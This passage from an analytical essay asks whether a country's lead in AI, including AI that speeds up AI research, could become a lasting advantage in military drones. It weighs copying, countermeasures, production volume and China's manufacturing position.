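The Gillis' forecast about drones in particular now looks wrong. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, Gilli and Gilli (2016) predicted that drones were unlikely to redistribute military power, because using them required costly supporting systems and experience in coordinating many advanced platforms. In June 2025, Ukraine released small drones from trucks near Russian airbases and damaged or destroyed dozens of aircraft. According to *Moving Targets*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, anyone can buy the hardware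 and software used in that operation.

Part of the forecast is better supported. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) explains that cheap attack drones usually have poor cameras and short flight times, so they depend on more expensive scout drones to find targets. Both armies try to shoot down the scouts because the attack drones are much less useful without them. A state that copies only the attack drone still has to build or buy scout drones.

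### AI that speeds up AI research

In the model above, the lead cannot exceed L. The best argument for a lasting lead is that L will grow, because the company with the best AI will use it to build the next one faster.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. The update reports unanimous agreement among the forecasters that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development substantially. It puts the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 between 35 and 65 percent. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

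Suppose a rival is eight months behind and the leader's AI research now runs twice as fast. Each month, the leader makes progress that would take the rival two. After a year, the gap has grown from eight months to 20, measured by how long the rival would need to close it alone. This reverses the earlier result about fielding. The rival would get the equivalent model in month 20 and field its drones in month 26, so a leader that needed 24 months would field first, though by only two months.

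The result depends on the leader speeding up more than the rival. If research on both sides became twice as fast, the rival could make up an eight-month lag in four months, so the lead would shrink. There are reasons to expect the leader to speed up more. Companies can use their newest models before anyone else, and the United States has far more computing power for experiments than China. The trend in TasteVal also suggests that even a slightly newer model makes research more efficient.

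For the lead to last, the rival must also be unable to copy the leader's progress. This year's measurements do not clearly show that the gap has begun to widen steadily. Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap for open models rose slightly, but the British government's estimate of the gap in cyber skills fell. Unreleased models could still be much further ahead.

Secrecy would make copying harder. GovAI advises frontier AI companies to watch closely for adversaries using their coding agents to develop drones, and to consider holding back their most advanced systems because rivals could distil them. But the hundreds of firms that write drone software can't use a model that stays inside an AI company. Ding and Dafoe's theory implies that this could be damaging, since they expect the advantage to come from a wide base of engineers rather than a few exceptional ones. Giving vetted defence firms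 access would reduce the damage, though each additional user would increase the risk of a leak.

A country with a large lead in AI would still have to turn it into a lead in drones. AI that surpassed experts at almost everything could help with much more than code. It could also write test plans, design factories and search for substitutes for Chinese parts. Ding and Dafoe think that most discussion of military AI neglects this indirect effect on industrial output. The effect could matter more than any improvement in a drone's software, but factories would take time to build even from perfect plans.

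Horowitz doubted in 2018 that any country could get far enough ahead in general AI to lock in its position before others caught up. His article covered narrow AI, so he said little more about this. Experts then disagreed about whether human-level AI was decades or centuries away, so his doubt deserves less weight now as a forecast of the technology. His point that followers can catch up quickly doesn't depend on those dates, and the short lag of open-weight models behind the leading ones supports it so far.

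More recent work is also divided on whether very capable AI would concentrate military power. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania, examines whether such AI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive abilities within reach of more people, which would be the opposite of a lasting lead. One proposal in the collection is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. That separation would be difficult for drones because the same navigation code can guide a delivery or an attack.

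### Countermeasures and numbers

A rival that can make a better drone miss its target does not have to match it. Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power* notes that Horowitz's book treats countering an innovation, forming alliances and becoming neutral as alternatives to adopting it.

Some countermeasures to AI are very cheap. Steckler describes how US Marines deceived an AI camera by using cardboard boxes as cover and posing as trees. He adds that China is reportedly training soldiers for "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. A better AI model could help engineers respond sooner, but only after someone has noticed the trick and collected examples of it.

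Simple technology can also compete directly with autonomy. Russia was the first to use first-person-view drones on fibre-optic cables, according to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025). This gave it a lead without a frontier model, and Ukraine then adopted the same method. PubAffairs Bruxelles, presenting lessons from a study by the French institute Ifri, describes electronic warfare as a continuous contest in software. Drones now use both computer vision and cable to resist jamming.

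A lead in autonomy software helps little if the buyer's best option is a drone that a human pilots through a fibre-optic cable. One such drone, the Shrike 10 Fiber, won the Pentagon's first Drone Dominance competition. Steckler reports that it scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points above the runner-up. The judging criteria included ease of use and speed of production.

Quantity can also outweigh quality. If one side launches 1,000 drones a day and 60 percent hit their targets, it gets 600 hits. A rival with a hit rate of only 40 percent gets 800 if it launches 2,000. Horowitz expects countries to compete on quantity when none can stay ahead in quality for long.

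Ukraine shows how far production can rise during a war. Seven companies there made about 5,000 drones in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. The centre calls this an increase of 900 percent, but its figures imply a 900-fold rise. Steckler puts Ukraine's use at roughly 9,000 drones a day.

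China is in the strongest position to compete this way. Its companies make over 80 percent of the drones sold commercially worldwide and 90 percent of those sold in the United States. China is on course to control the market for the simple chips that drones use for flight control and communications. The United States still leads in the more powerful chips for onboard autonomy, although GovAI warns that competitors already claim better efficiency or lower prices. If China stays a few months behind in AI but can build several times as many drones, American software would have to be much better to make up the difference.
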